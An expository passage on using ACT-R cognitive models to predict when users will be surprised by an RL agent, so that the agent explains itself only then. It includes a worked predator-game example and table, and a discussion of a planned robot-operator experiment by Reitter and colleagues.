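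This kind of cognitive model predicts what the player will do. To anticipate surprise, a system has to predict what the user expects the agent to do, which may differ from what the user would do once they have watched the agent for a while. The model could store the user's experiences of playing and of watching the agent in the same memory.

For example, suppose a user of the predator game has been two steps from the predator four times and dodged sideways each time. These memories are 100 time steps old when the user first sees the agent in the same position. The agent model predicts that the agent will wait. The user model contains only memories of dodging, so it predicts that the user will be surprised. The system therefore explains that the agent is about to wait because of its distance from the predator.

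The system then adds what the user has seen to the user model. Suppose all the memories match the situation equally well, there is no noise and the temperature is 1. With ACT-R's default rate of forgetting, each memory has a weight of 1 divided by the square root of its age. If the agent reaches the same position 16 steps later, the four dodges are 116 steps old and have a total weight of 0.37, while the one wait has a weight of 0.25. The chance that the user expects the agent to wait is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.37) = 40%. The table continues the example, with the system giving an explanation whenever this chance is below 50%.

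| Time step | Waits the user has seen | Chance that the user expects a wait | Does the system explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | Yes |
| 16 | 1 | 40% | Yes |
| 32 | 2 | 55% | No |
| 1,032 | 3 | 44% | Yes |

The system stops explaining once the user has probably learned the habit, and explains it again after a long break. The example assumes that watching the agent wait leaves as strong a memory as dodging does, and that the explanation leaves none. Anyone building a real system would have to check both assumptions.

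The system would also need to avoid false alarms. As with the gridworld models, many disagreements could come from the models' own errors, and explaining every one would cause constant interruptions. The system could instead explain a disagreement only when both models were confident, and ignore differences between equally good routes.

Mitsopoulos and colleagues did not test their proposal on users. *Cognitive Models Predicting Surprise in Robot Operators*, by Reitter, Xu and colleagues, describes an experiment that comes close to such a test. An ACT-R model predicts the path an operator would plan for a robot. In the model, the operator chooses the straight segment that brings the robot closest to the goal, repeats this from the new position, and backtracks if stuck. When the robot's path differs from the predicted one, the robot explains why, for instance by saying that it has seen glass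 on the floor and is going around it.

The experiment compares these selective explanations with no explanations, explanations on request, and continuous, detailed explanations, while participants divide their attention between the robot and a second task. Reitter and colleagues planned to report on 40 participants but had not finished the experiment when they published the description. They also planned a follow-up on appropriate trust, with one robot that performs well and another that avoids harmless glass but tries to drive through water, which it cannot handle. They did not fit the operator model to each participant or describe the robot as a deep RL agent, so even a positive result would support only part of the proposal.

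The design also leaves the cause of any benefit unclear. Selective explanations are less frequent than continuous ones, so they might help only because they interrupt less. To find out whether predicting surprise matters, researchers could add a group that receives the same number of explanations at random moments. If this group predicts the agent as well as the group that receives selective explanations, the user model isn't improving people's predictions.
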